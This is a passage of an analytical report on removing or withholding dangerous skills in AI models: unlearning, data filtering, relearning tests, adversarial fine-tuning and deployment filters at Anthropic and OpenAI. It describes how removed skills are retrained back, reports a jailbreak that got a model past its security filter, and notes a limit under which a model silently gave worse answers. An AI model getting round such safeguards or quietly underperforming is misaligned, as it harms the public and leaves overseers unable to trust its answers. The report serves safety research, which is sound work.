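With α at zero nothing changes, and with α and β both at one the old weights disappear. The developer then trains the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one until it performs almost as well on the skills worth keeping. A larger α makes the unwanted skill harder to bring back but increases the computing needed for the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted retraining as well as a model that had never learned the skill, using 60–80% of the computing needed to train such a model from scratch. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

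Those figures come from small models and from unwanted skills with clear boundaries (Korean, or multiplication and division). On the two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B, UNDO made the removal of WMDP knowledge more durable but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%, and some rival methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, because it used text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

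A developer who still has old checkpoints may find it cheaper to retrain from one than to use UNDO. In the earlier invented case, a company spent $300 million on pretraining and $120 million on the later stages. If UNDO's ratio held at that scale, which nobody has shown, the company would pay $180–240 million to remove a skill that the later stages had added. It could instead go back to the pretrained checkpoint and repeat the later stages for $120 million. UNDO would then make sense only if the later training had produced something valuable that the company could not easily produce again. But if the company was going to distil the model anyway, as many do to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run, unlearning the skill first would add little to the cost.

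### Keeping the skill in its own weights

A developer can also prepare for removal before training starts. Gradient routing reserves a small part of the model for a skill that may need removing, and directs what the model learns about that skill there. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested an improved version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. When the model trains on text labeled as covering the unwanted subject, SGTM changes only the reserved weights. On some of the ordinary text, it switches the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole model as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

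Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia, treating biology as the unwanted subject. They then deleted the reserved weights and measured how much biology text it took to bring the model back to the level of a normally trained one. It took 92 million word fragments, compared with 13 million after RMU. A model trained on data that left out biology and related subjects also needed 92 million. Training with SGTM was less efficient than normal training, by the equivalent of 5–6% of the computing.

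The method does not need perfect labels. In a smaller experiment on keeping English and removing Spanish, Shilov and colleagues left up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. Some Spanish leaked into the weights outside the reserved part, but only as much as a normal model would learn from 0.5–2% of that unlabelled text. This leakage was smaller in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters. It stays low because, once labelled examples have trained the reserved weights on Spanish, unlabelled Spanish mostly changes those same weights.

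Of the methods tested so far, this one does most to weaken the claim that training is permanent. A single training run produces a full model and a reduced one, so a developer could publish the reduced model and keep the full one on its own servers. However, the developer has to decide this before training, and a thief who took the full weights would have the skill. Shilov and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text because the models were too small to do dangerous tasks. They also expect that a model without the knowledge could still use it if somebody supplied it in a prompt, and an agent's software supplies information to the model all the time.

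Nobody seems to have tried SGTM on long-task reinforcement learning. Labelling would be easier there than for biology, because the developer chooses the practice tasks and knows which ones are long. Separating the skill to be removed from related skills would be harder. The reduced Wikipedia model did worse on medicine, chemistry and environmental science than a model that had trained on those subjects without the biology articles. Long programming tasks also teach ordinary programming. If that improvement ended up in the reserved weights, deleting them would remove it too, much as deleting one of the separate skill adapters described earlier would.

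### A protocol for agentic skill

The experiments on facts and tools suggest how a developer could test the removal of agentic capability, though nobody has published such a test. The developer would need a comparison model that never had the skill. The natural choice is the checkpoint from before agentic training, given the same safety and style training as the final model but no long tasks. If the pretraining data contained agent records, this baseline already has some of the skill, and the test can only show whether the unlearned model has returned to that level.

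1. Write down what should go (say, finishing programming tasks that take a person more than four hours) and what should stay (short programming tasks, writing, general knowledge), with the largest loss that would be acceptable on the second list.
2. Measure the original agent, the unlearned model and the baseline on both lists, all with the same software and tools. Repeat with a second scaffold, in case the tools make up for what the weights have lost.
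3. Retrain all three in exactly the same way on some types of long task, and test them on types that the retraining left out.
4. Repeat with several amounts of retraining and several settings, and report the setting that brings back the most.
5. Check the things that should stay again after retraining. Xu and colleagues recommend this because retraining can itself damage a model.

The baseline is there to show how much any model gains from the practice. With S as the score on the held-out tasks after retraining, the share of the skill that survived is

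(S of the unlearned model − S of the baseline) / (S of the original − S of the baseline)

Zero means that the unlearned model is no better placed than one that never had the skill, and one means that the unlearning only hid it. Lee and colleagues use a ratio of this form, turned the other way round, to compare their methods. Invented scores show how it works:

| Model | Before retraining | After a little | After a lot |
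|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 70% | 71% | 72% |
| Baseline that never had the skill | 20% | 24% | 45% |
| Unlearned model A | 20% | 25% | 46% |
| Unlearned model B | 18% | 62% | 71% |

Before retraining, A and B look about equally safe, with B slightly safer. After a little retraining, the surviving share is 2% for A and 81% for B. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate would be misleading for a skill because it doesn't include a baseline. After a lot of retraining, it gives 64% for A, although A has gained almost exactly as much as the baseline.

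A result like A's would count as removal if it held at every amount of retraining that an outsider could plausibly afford and the abilities on the second list had not fallen by more than the agreed amount. The developer should train several baselines with different random starting points, and accept the unlearned model only if its results fall within their spread. It should also check that the model isn't slow to relearn merely because unlearning damaged it in general, as Shilov and colleagues did by comparing their model with others that were equally weak on ordinary text. A result like B's is conclusive, and the developer should treat the skill as still present. A's result is provisional, because a different kind of retraining might recover the skill.

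If a company only sells access to a model and offers no fine-tuning, its customers can't retrain it, so suppressing the skill well may be enough until somebody steals a copy. If the company plans to publish the weights, it should judge removal by the retraining test, with as much retraining as a well-funded group could pay for.

The practical obstacle is a shortage of long tasks. A score based on only the 31 longest tasks in METR's set has a margin of error of up to about 18 percentage points either way. An agent that has undergone unlearning could recover much of its skill on the longest tasks without the test showing a clear difference.

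## Testing how easily a withheld skill can be added or appears by itself

A developer that never trains a skill into a model has nothing to remove later. How much withholding a skill protects anyone depends on how much training it takes to add the skill afterwards, and on whether the model learns it anyway while being trained on other things. Researchers have measured the amount of training needed mostly for knowledge, because they can leave a subject out of the training data and then count how much text it takes to teach it.

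### Leaving a subject out of the training data

Developers call this data filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested it on medicine, because the models they could afford to train were too small to show any dangerous skill. They wanted the models to stay good at biology, a related subject. They used a classifier (a small model that sorts text) to mark the medical material in a collection of educational web pages, then trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on that collection.

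They tried dropping every document that the classifier judged to be medical, and they also tried replacing only the medical word fragments with placeholders. Replacing fragments keeps the rest of a harmless page that mentions a disease in passing. It also removes medical remarks from pages about other subjects, which a model can learn from. In 2019 Radford and others trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on English pages, and it picked up some basic French from the few that contained French phrases.

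To measure how much medicine a filtered model had failed to learn, Rathi and Radford calculated

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an ordinary model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold after document filtering and more than 7,000-fold after fragment filtering, and it grew with model size in both cases. The 7,000 figure is less certain because it seems to depend on extending the trend to ordinary models smaller than any in the experiment. The models received training text in proportion to their size, so computing rose with roughly the square of the number of parameters, and the smallest model used about 1/870 as much computing as the largest.

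The other tests don't have this problem. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as someone guessing. Their scores in other subjects hardly changed, apart from a slight drop in biology after fragment filtering. When they answered health questions in their own words, they made mistakes such as describing bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Someone who has the weights can still teach a filtered model medicine. To measure how much training this takes, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. They compared filtering with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representation of a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with medical fragments removed from its data needed 13 times as much medical text as the RMU model, and the model trained with whole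 documents removed needed 1.5 times as much.

The slowdown of 7,000 measures how weak the model is at medicine when training ends, while the figure of 13 from the relearning test measures how long it stays that way once someone tries to change it. The second figure matters more for published weights. Larger models also needed less relearning, as a share of the computing spent on pretraining, whichever method Rathi and Radford used. As models grew, that share fell more slowly with filtering than with RMU.

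O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on a more dangerous subject. They used a blocklist to remove documents from the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, to suppress knowledge related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Rathi and Radford, the model withstood hostile fine-tuning about ten times better than the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining. That roughly agrees with the medical experiments, although the two teams filtered in different ways.

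Filtering a subject out of a model's training data might make the model harder to control when that subject comes up. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model with fragments removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without starting to refuse ordinary requests. The model with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Filtering fragments therefore did not reduce the developer's control, at least when the model had to refuse the whole subject. But the filtered models were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily train them to discuss infections but not neurology.

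### Working against the subject during pretraining

A filtered model can still pick up some of the subject from the text that remains. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used the removed documents to counter this. They dropped the most medical fifth of the same kind of web text and pretrained a model on the rest. After every 50 training steps, they took one gradient ascent step, which raised the model's loss on the most medical documents they had removed. Gradient ascent usually damages a finished model, but the damage was small when ordinary training continued between these steps.

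They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted how much text it took to match a model trained on everything. The table gives the amounts in millions of word fragments. They applied RMU to the model that had already gone through document filtering.

| Parameters | Documents filtered | Fragments filtered | Documents filtered, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
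| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, undoing DETER took 20 times as much medical text as undoing document filtering alone, and the gap grew with model size. But it still took only 2.09 million word fragments, roughly the text of fifteen long books. Pretraining used some 20 billion, or about 20 per parameter, so this was about 0.01% of the original training text. Anyone who can run the model has the resources to train it on that much text.

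Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning their two largest models until the fine-tuning reached 0.08% of pretraining. At that point, the DETER model still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered model, but no worse than the fragment-filtered one. A determined outsider would therefore have erased most of the difference between the methods.

Fragment filtering beat document filtering in both papers, but by different margins. In Rathi and Radford's largest model, fragment filtering resisted attempts to add the withheld skill almost nine times as long as document filtering did, and in Glarou and Jaggi's it resisted about twice as long. The teams trained different models and set their filters differently, so a developer should not plan around any one multiple.

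Rathi and Radford, like Glarou and Jaggi, measured training only until the filtered model caught up with an unfiltered model of the same size. An unfiltered model of one billion parameters is far from having a doctor's skill. Anyone who wanted real medical skill would have to train either model much further, and the experiments don't measure whether filtering would still slow them down by then.

### Whether agency behaves like knowledge

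Filtering works for medical knowledge because a classifier can tell medical text from other text, and a model trained without that text can't infer the dose of a drug. Text that teaches agentic capability is as hard to identify for filtering as it is for a forget set, because ordinary text is full of people following instructions and correcting their own errors. The closest equivalent of a medical document is a record of an agent at work, which a developer could filter out.

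The pretraining experiment described at the start of this report shows roughly what would remain. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, researchers from Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University ran a base model as an agent before it was trained to follow instructions. They gave it the first three steps of another model's work on a task and let it continue the text. Their software ran each command the model wrote and added the result, for up to 30 steps. The model received one hint if it tried to submit before changing anything or kept repeating itself.

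The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 faults in real programs for the agent to repair. The researchers' own model repaired about 10% of them at the end of the second stage of pretraining, before it had seen any records of agents. At the end of the third stage, which introduced those records, it repaired 27%. After two more stages, it repaired only 31%. The third stage also raised the length of text the model trained on from 8,000 word fragments to 32,000, so the jump can't be attributed to the records alone.

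A developer that kept agent records out of the data might therefore have ended up with a model nearer to 10% than to 30%, but that model would still have had some of the skill. The second-stage model had learned to write commands in the right form, and 97% of its tool calls were valid. It was much worse at deciding what to do with them, and only 36% of its attempts ended in a repair that the software could apply.

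The researchers also tested base models from other companies, which repaired between 4% and 39% of the faults on the first attempt, depending on the model and the scaffold. They compared two of these models with the finished versions that the companies sell or publish. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B scored 34% as a base model and 49% as a finished one, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 scored 38% and 74%. The finished models were much more persistent. After a failed test, the base version of MiMo made a valid new attempt 28% of the time and the finished version 57%. The finished version was also more than three times as likely to explicitly submit its work. The comparison is rough because the base models ran on adapted software and began with three steps of help.

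So pretraining supplies a good part of the skill, and later training makes it dependable. This is awkward for a company that intends to withhold agency, because later training is the easiest part to leave out, but an outsider who has the weights can add it.

### Seventy-eight demonstrations

It is hard to say how much later training is needed to add a withheld skill. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports improving an agent with 78 examples. Four doctoral students worked through 78 programming and research jobs with OpenAI's GPT-5, repeating each job until it succeeded and recording everything. Sixty of the jobs came from professional developers and researchers, and the LIMI team generated the other 18 from changes to public software projects. The records averaged 42,400 word fragments each, or about 3.3 million in total.

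Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion parameters, on these records. Its average score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long jobs such as building a chat program in stages, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. The score of a smaller version with 106 billion parameters rose from 17.0% to 34.3%. The size of the data set did not explain the gain. Fine-tuning GLM-4.5 on 10,000 records from another collection raised its score to 47.8%, and fine-tuning it on a set of 260 records lowered its score to 29.2%.

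LIMI used 78 examples to improve the agentic skill of GLM-4.5, which was already an agent. Its developers had trained it for reasoning, coding and agentic work together, and Xiao and colleagues cite its 90.6% success rate at calling tools. LIMI therefore doesn't show that 78 examples could turn a model that only answers questions into an agent. If they could, withholding agentic training would protect almost nothing.

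Much of what they taught may also have been how to work in one piece of software. The students recorded their work in a particular command-line program, and Xiao and colleagues ran AgencyBench in the same program. Before the fine-tuning, GLM-4.5 averaged 42.1% in that program and 48.7% without it on seven other tests of coding and tool use, so it was working badly with the software. After the fine-tuning, it averaged 45.6% with the program and 50.0% without it. The gain with the program was much smaller than the gain on AgencyBench. (The paper reports that the average with the program rose from 43.0% to 57.2%, but that average includes the AgencyBench scores, and the figures in the paper's columns give 54.0% rather than 57.2%.)

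The training and the test may also overlap. The paper's example of a rich request is to build a Gomoku board game in five stages, from a simple board to a strong computer opponent. One of the ten AgencyBench jobs is to build a Gomoku game in much the same way.

Still, 78 records cost very little, so it would be rash to dismiss the result. It suggests that a small team can get noticeably more agency out of a model that already has most of the necessary abilities. This is most worrying for a developer that gave its model light agentic training and hoped it would stay mediocre. To find out whether the result also applies to a developer that skipped agentic training entirely, somebody would need to repeat the experiment on a base model that had seen no agent records, with 78, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and test the results on jobs that take people days. A study from Tencent and Shanghai Jiao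 Tong was a step in this direction. Several base models received the same light fine-tuning and their ranking stayed the same, which suggests that light fine-tuning mostly brings out what pretraining has already put in.

### Playing the attacker before publication

Companies that publish weights can measure for themselves how hard it is to add a withheld skill. OpenAI did so in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, its first openly published language model since GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers used reinforcement learning to try to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. For biology, the model practised tasks related to creating a threat, with access to a web browser. For hacking, it worked as a coding agent on capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a prepared system to find a hidden piece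 of text.

The modified model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI then sold only as a service and had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. It might have given a slight advantage in biology over other published models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

The method is better suited to agentic capability than a relearning test on medical papers, because the hostile training is itself agentic. It can test both skills the developer withheld and skills it tried to remove. OpenAI had more money and expertise than most attackers, so a weak result from a serious attempt is reassuring.

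However, OpenAI tested only what its own staff could do with the methods of mid-2025, and the weights will still be available when training methods are better and cheaper. The comparison with other published models shows that gpt-oss added little to a danger that already existed, which is a good reason to publish one more model of the same strength. It is much weaker evidence that a company whose model is well ahead of the others can safely publish it, and such a company has the most to lose if the test turns out to be wrong.

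### Hacking skill at Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic tried to hold back hacking skill in three successive models that it sold to the public, and it published enough results to show what happened. Hacking has two parts, which behave differently in this case. Finding a vulnerability means noticing a flaw in a program, which software companies do routinely to repair their own products. Exploiting it means writing code that uses the flaw to take control of a computer.

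Anthropic tried to lower Claude Opus 4.7's hacking skill during training, writing that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", as ITPro reported. thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the model's hacking skill to be similar to that of Opus 4.6, although it was ahead in general ability. This would be consistent with the attempt having worked, but Anthropic has not published a version of Opus 4.7 trained without it, so nobody outside the company can tell what it achieved.

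Anthropic "intentionally avoided" training its next model, Opus 4.8, and later Opus 5 on hacking tasks, according to the company announcement quoted in Willison's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026). Both models still got better at hacking. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, that model did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most hacking tests when the company switched off its safeguards. Opus 5, released eight weeks later, showed a larger improvement.

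The results below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which Anthropic tested without safeguards. Mythos 5 is better at hacking than Opus 5, and Anthropic does not offer it to the general public.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs in which the model caused at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| The same programs: complete takeovers | 0 | 4 | 13 |
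| Known Firefox flaws: at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Known Firefox flaws: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine: complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Simulated attacks with several stages | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 is level with Mythos 5 or just behind it on the tests in the first and third rows, which are closest to finding flaws. It does worse on the others, most clearly on Firefox, where Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 88% of attempts and Opus 5 in 52%. Anthropic says that Opus 5's hacking skill probably comes from general improvement. If so, the lack of practice may explain why it is weaker at exploitation.

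This is the closest published thing to a natural experiment, because the two models are about equal overall. On Anthropic's index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, Opus 5 scores 162.1 and Mythos 5 scores 161.3, a difference well inside the margin of error. If their general ability is the same, training could explain the gap in exploitation skill. But the models may also differ in size and in other parts of their training. A clean comparison would be between two versions of Opus 5, one with hacking practice and one without, and Anthropic has not published one.

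Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. This is a much weaker step than filtering writing about security out of the pretraining text. The medical experiments suggest that a filter would have limited the skill more, though it would have damaged ordinary programming, because the same knowledge helps people write safe code.

On the two browser tests, Opus 5's progress without any practice was larger than its remaining gap to Mythos 5, even if withholding caused the whole gap. Between May and July, the number of working Firefox exploits rose from 22 to 131, and the missing practice would account for the remaining gap of 90. On complete takeovers of open-source programs and on simulated attacks, the gap is larger than the progress. A developer that had relied on not training the skill would still have had a model in July that could do much of what the developer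 had hoped to avoid.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that an early version of Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 at attacking simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to move from machine to machine through a chain of steps. It completed an attack on a simulated company in eight out of ten attempts. On a network with basic defences, it got one step further than any previous model but did not finish. The institute judged that it could attack small companies with weak security once it was inside their network.

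The difference probably comes from what the tests require. The institute builds its networks with outdated software, faulty settings and reused passwords, so an attacker needs patience and planning more than a new exploit. Planning over many steps is an agentic capability, and Anthropic had trained Opus 5 heavily for that. No one was defending the networks, so the results are weaker evidence about attacks on a well-run company. But they do show that general agentic ability can make up for much of a narrow skill that a developer withholds.

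Despite the missing practice, Opus 5 was much better at hacking than Opus 4.8, so Anthropic still gave it filters close to those of Fable 5, the strongest model it sells to everyone. The one exception is that Opus 5 may look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The filters still block the same search in finished programs, which attackers are more likely to have. Anthropic loosened its limits on finding flaws, where Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5, and kept them on exploiting flaws, where it was weaker. It said it made the exception because searching source code is useful to programmers.

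### One price for the developer and the attacker

A developer deciding whether to withhold agentic training would like the skill to be easy for itself to add later and hard for everyone else. That seems unlikely from the experiments, because the developer and outsiders start from the same weights and use the same methods. The difficulty of adding the skill determines how hard it is for the developer to reverse its decision, and it is also the only barrier left once the weights are public.

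Suppose first that the invented company from earlier, which would spend $100 million on agentic training, could give its pretrained model most of the skill with a few dozen good demonstrations. It could wait a year, watch what happens to its competitors, and add the skill in a week for the cost of a few salaries. Waiting would cost it only the sales it missed in the meantime. But if it had published the pretrained weights, a graduate student could have added the skill just as quickly.

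If there were no shortcut and anyone who wanted the skill had to spend roughly $100 million, withholding it from published weights would stop almost everyone except large companies and governments. The company would also have more to lose by waiting, because it could not have an agent within a month of deciding to build one.

For long tasks, the truth probably lies between these cases and depends on the level of skill. Basic skill seems easy to add, since base models already fix a good share of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified and light fine-tuning improves on that. Getting from a model that sometimes succeeds to one that reliably does days of work seems to need long reinforcement learning on many tasks. OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss is weak evidence for this, because even that did not bring the model up to o3's level. If so, withholding would protect best against the strongest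 form of the skill, for as long as adding it takes that much training.

Outsiders still lack the developer's practice tasks and scoring programs, and its knowledge of which ones work, so they have to build their own. But they can buy help, as Xiao and colleagues did when they used GPT-5 to produce their 78 demonstrations. Any company that sells a strong agent therefore makes it easier to add agency to someone else's model, and a developer that withholds agency cannot prevent this.

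If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and offers no fine-tuning, it can withhold a skill and still add it easily later, without giving others the same ability. Someone who stole the weights would still have to train the model to add the skill, but that is little protection if 78 demonstrations can teach much of it.

A developer that withholds a skill has to test every new model for it, even if no outsider tries to add it, because general improvements can produce much of the skill within two months. Anthropic caught the change in Opus 5's hacking skill because it ran the same exploitation tests on each model with the safeguards off, and it used the scores to set limits on use.

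## Checking whether limits on use can be loosened and tightened again

The argument for more caution in training has a second premise, that a developer can change limits on use at will. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI changed their limits often enough to test this premise. Anthropic, whose record is fuller, gave a model to a few dozen organisations, sold its successor to everyone, withdrew that successor, brought it back and then relaxed its filters twice, all in less than five months.

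| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners | First release |
| 2 June | It invites about 150 more organisations | Looser |
| 9 June | It sells Claude Fable 5 to everyone and gives Claude Mythos 5 to the partners | Looser |
| 12 June | It suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US government order | Tighter |
| 26 June | The government lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Looser |
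| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a stricter filter | Looser, but still tighter than on 9 June |
| 7 August | Anthropic narrows Fable 5's biology filter | Looser |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 may search for software flaws, and new accounts lose a feature that helped with distillation | Looser for most users |

### Loosening the limits on Anthropic's strongest models

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but did not put it on sale, saying the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. Willison agreed with the decision (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). The first partners used the model to search their own software and found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The next 150 organisations had to meet Anthropic's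 security requirements before joining.

When Anthropic expanded the scheme on 2 June, it wrote that selling such a model to everyone would require safeguards that it had not built yet and, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. Seven days later it put Fable 5 on general sale and said the safeguards were robust enough. They may have been nearly ready on 2 June, since Anthropic had doubled the staff working on them in the month before the launch, but outsiders could not have known that from the earlier statement. Hired testers and a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden requests, though the UK AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a short trial.

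Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different software around it. Fable 5's filters are classifiers that screen for attempts at distillation as well as the subjects mentioned earlier. Anthropic reported at launch that they passed a request to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. Vetted partners get Mythos 5, which doesn't have the cybersecurity filter. Anthropic can move a customer from one version to the other without further training, which is the clearest support for the second premise.

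Loosening the filter itself without losing protection is slower. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests it expects to be harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the filter usually gains nothing dangerous. It calls this a safety margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A developer can shrink the margin in an afternoon by moving the boundary, but it then loses some of the protection. To allow more harmless requests and still block the dangerous ones, it has to build a better classifier.

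Anthropic loosened its limits on biology questions after launching Fable 5 with almost all of them blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. After the launch, Anthropic's staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained it. The update arrived 59 days after the launch and reduced biology-related handovers to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model. Anthropic wrote that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on dangerous material, but gave no figure in the announcement for how much it misses. Outsiders would need that figure to judge whether the loosening was safe.

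Anthropic's figure for cybersecurity has a similar problem. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, people who program with the new model can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of that reduction comes from Anthropic's decision to allow searching software for flaws, as it had already done with Opus 5. Writing code that exploits the flaws remains blocked. A fall in interventions can therefore come from fewer filter mistakes or from a change in what the developer forbids, and the percentage doesn't separate the two.

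Anthropic also relaxed a limit unrelated to the model's answers. When it launched Fable 5, it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Customers disliked this. In September Anthropic announced a system that would store the data in the customer's own cloud account instead, arriving in stages from the autumn. Until the system arrived, eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. Anthropic therefore gave up the old protection for those customers before the new one was ready, although its filters still work in real time.

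One of Fable 5's original limits was invisible to users. When someone asked for help building advanced AI, the model deliberately gave a worse answer without saying so. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Behold Mythos!* reports that developers were furious and that Anthropic quickly replaced the limit with a visible refusal or handover. Users could object only because Anthropic had described the limit in its own documentation. The methods listed there included a form of fine-tuning, so the limit might have involved changing the model slightly, which makes restricting use harder to distinguish from training.

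### OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI divided access in a similar way when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classes it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The release began with a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use the most advanced hacking features. OpenAI planned to extend these to Daybreak Blue, a tier of its security scheme meant for defenders, and warned that the filters would hinder users more at launch than it ultimately intended.

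Some of Astra's limits are in its weights because OpenAI trained it to refuse forbidden requests. In tests that used tricks to get around the rules, it refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers then check for forbidden requests that the model didn't refuse. OpenAI can switch off a classifier, but it has to retrain the model to remove a trained refusal.

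That may be why OpenAI loosened the limits by releasing another model. On 5 November it introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a variant of Astra that helps approved security professionals find and exploit flaws. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI said that the new model beat Astra on most hacking tasks even when Astra did not refuse, so it was more than Astra with the refusals removed. The published scores are less one-sided. GPT-6 Cyber solved all 11 scenarios in one outside evaluation, where Astra solved eight, but it passed 90 of the 288 challenges in another, where Astra passed 96.

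Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* reports that to use the model, companies have to prove their identity, accept limits on what they do with it and pass a security review. Individual researchers need an invitation and a physical security key. OpenAI can withdraw a customer's access by closing the account. But the new weights now exist, and anyone who stole them would get a model that helps with attacks more readily than the public Astra does.

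### The suspension of Fable 5

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described it as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone the same day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) refers to a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

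An order aimed at some users cut off all of them because the company had no way to apply it more narrowly. Americans lost access to Fable 5, and the partners who were using Mythos 5 to protect important software lost access to it. To tighten a limit for one group, a developer must already know who its customers are.

The government had seen a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its filter. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said that the order gave no details of the security concern and that the government had described the evidence only verbally.

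Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor. The company tested its older models and some from competitors. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight models it named reproduced the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. If that is right, attackers could have used other models to do almost everything that suspending Fable 5 prevented. However, Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a strong interest in getting its product back. It also said that it had worked through the report with Amazon and the government, and that government testers considered both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, but that is Anthropic's account of their opinion.

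To get the order lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. It also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing for joint research. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) puts the length of the suspension at 19 days.

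Fable 5 came back with tighter limits. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier interrupted more harmless programming work, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users also complained about blocked questions on basic biology. Two months later Anthropic loosened the limits again and allowed Fable 5.1 to search for software flaws, which was most of what the Amazon researchers had tricked Fable 5 into doing.

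The suspension shows that a company can withdraw even a model with a huge number of users from its own servers within hours. It is much weaker evidence that a company would choose to, because Anthropic was obeying an order. Anthropic objected publicly, writing that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It thinks governments should have the power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Until such a process exists, tightening a limit depends on the developer's own judgement or on a sudden order like this one.

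### Why tightening gets harder with time

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have built much around it. OpenAI met more resistance in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been the main model in ChatGPT for more than a year. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to GPT-4o's warmer manner, and within about a day chief executive Sam Altman promised to bring it back for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Removing GPT-4o was a product decision, and users might accept a safety measure more readily. Still, OpenAI managed to withdraw the model for good only when a small share of users still chose it, and withdrawing a dangerous model is more urgent when many people use it.

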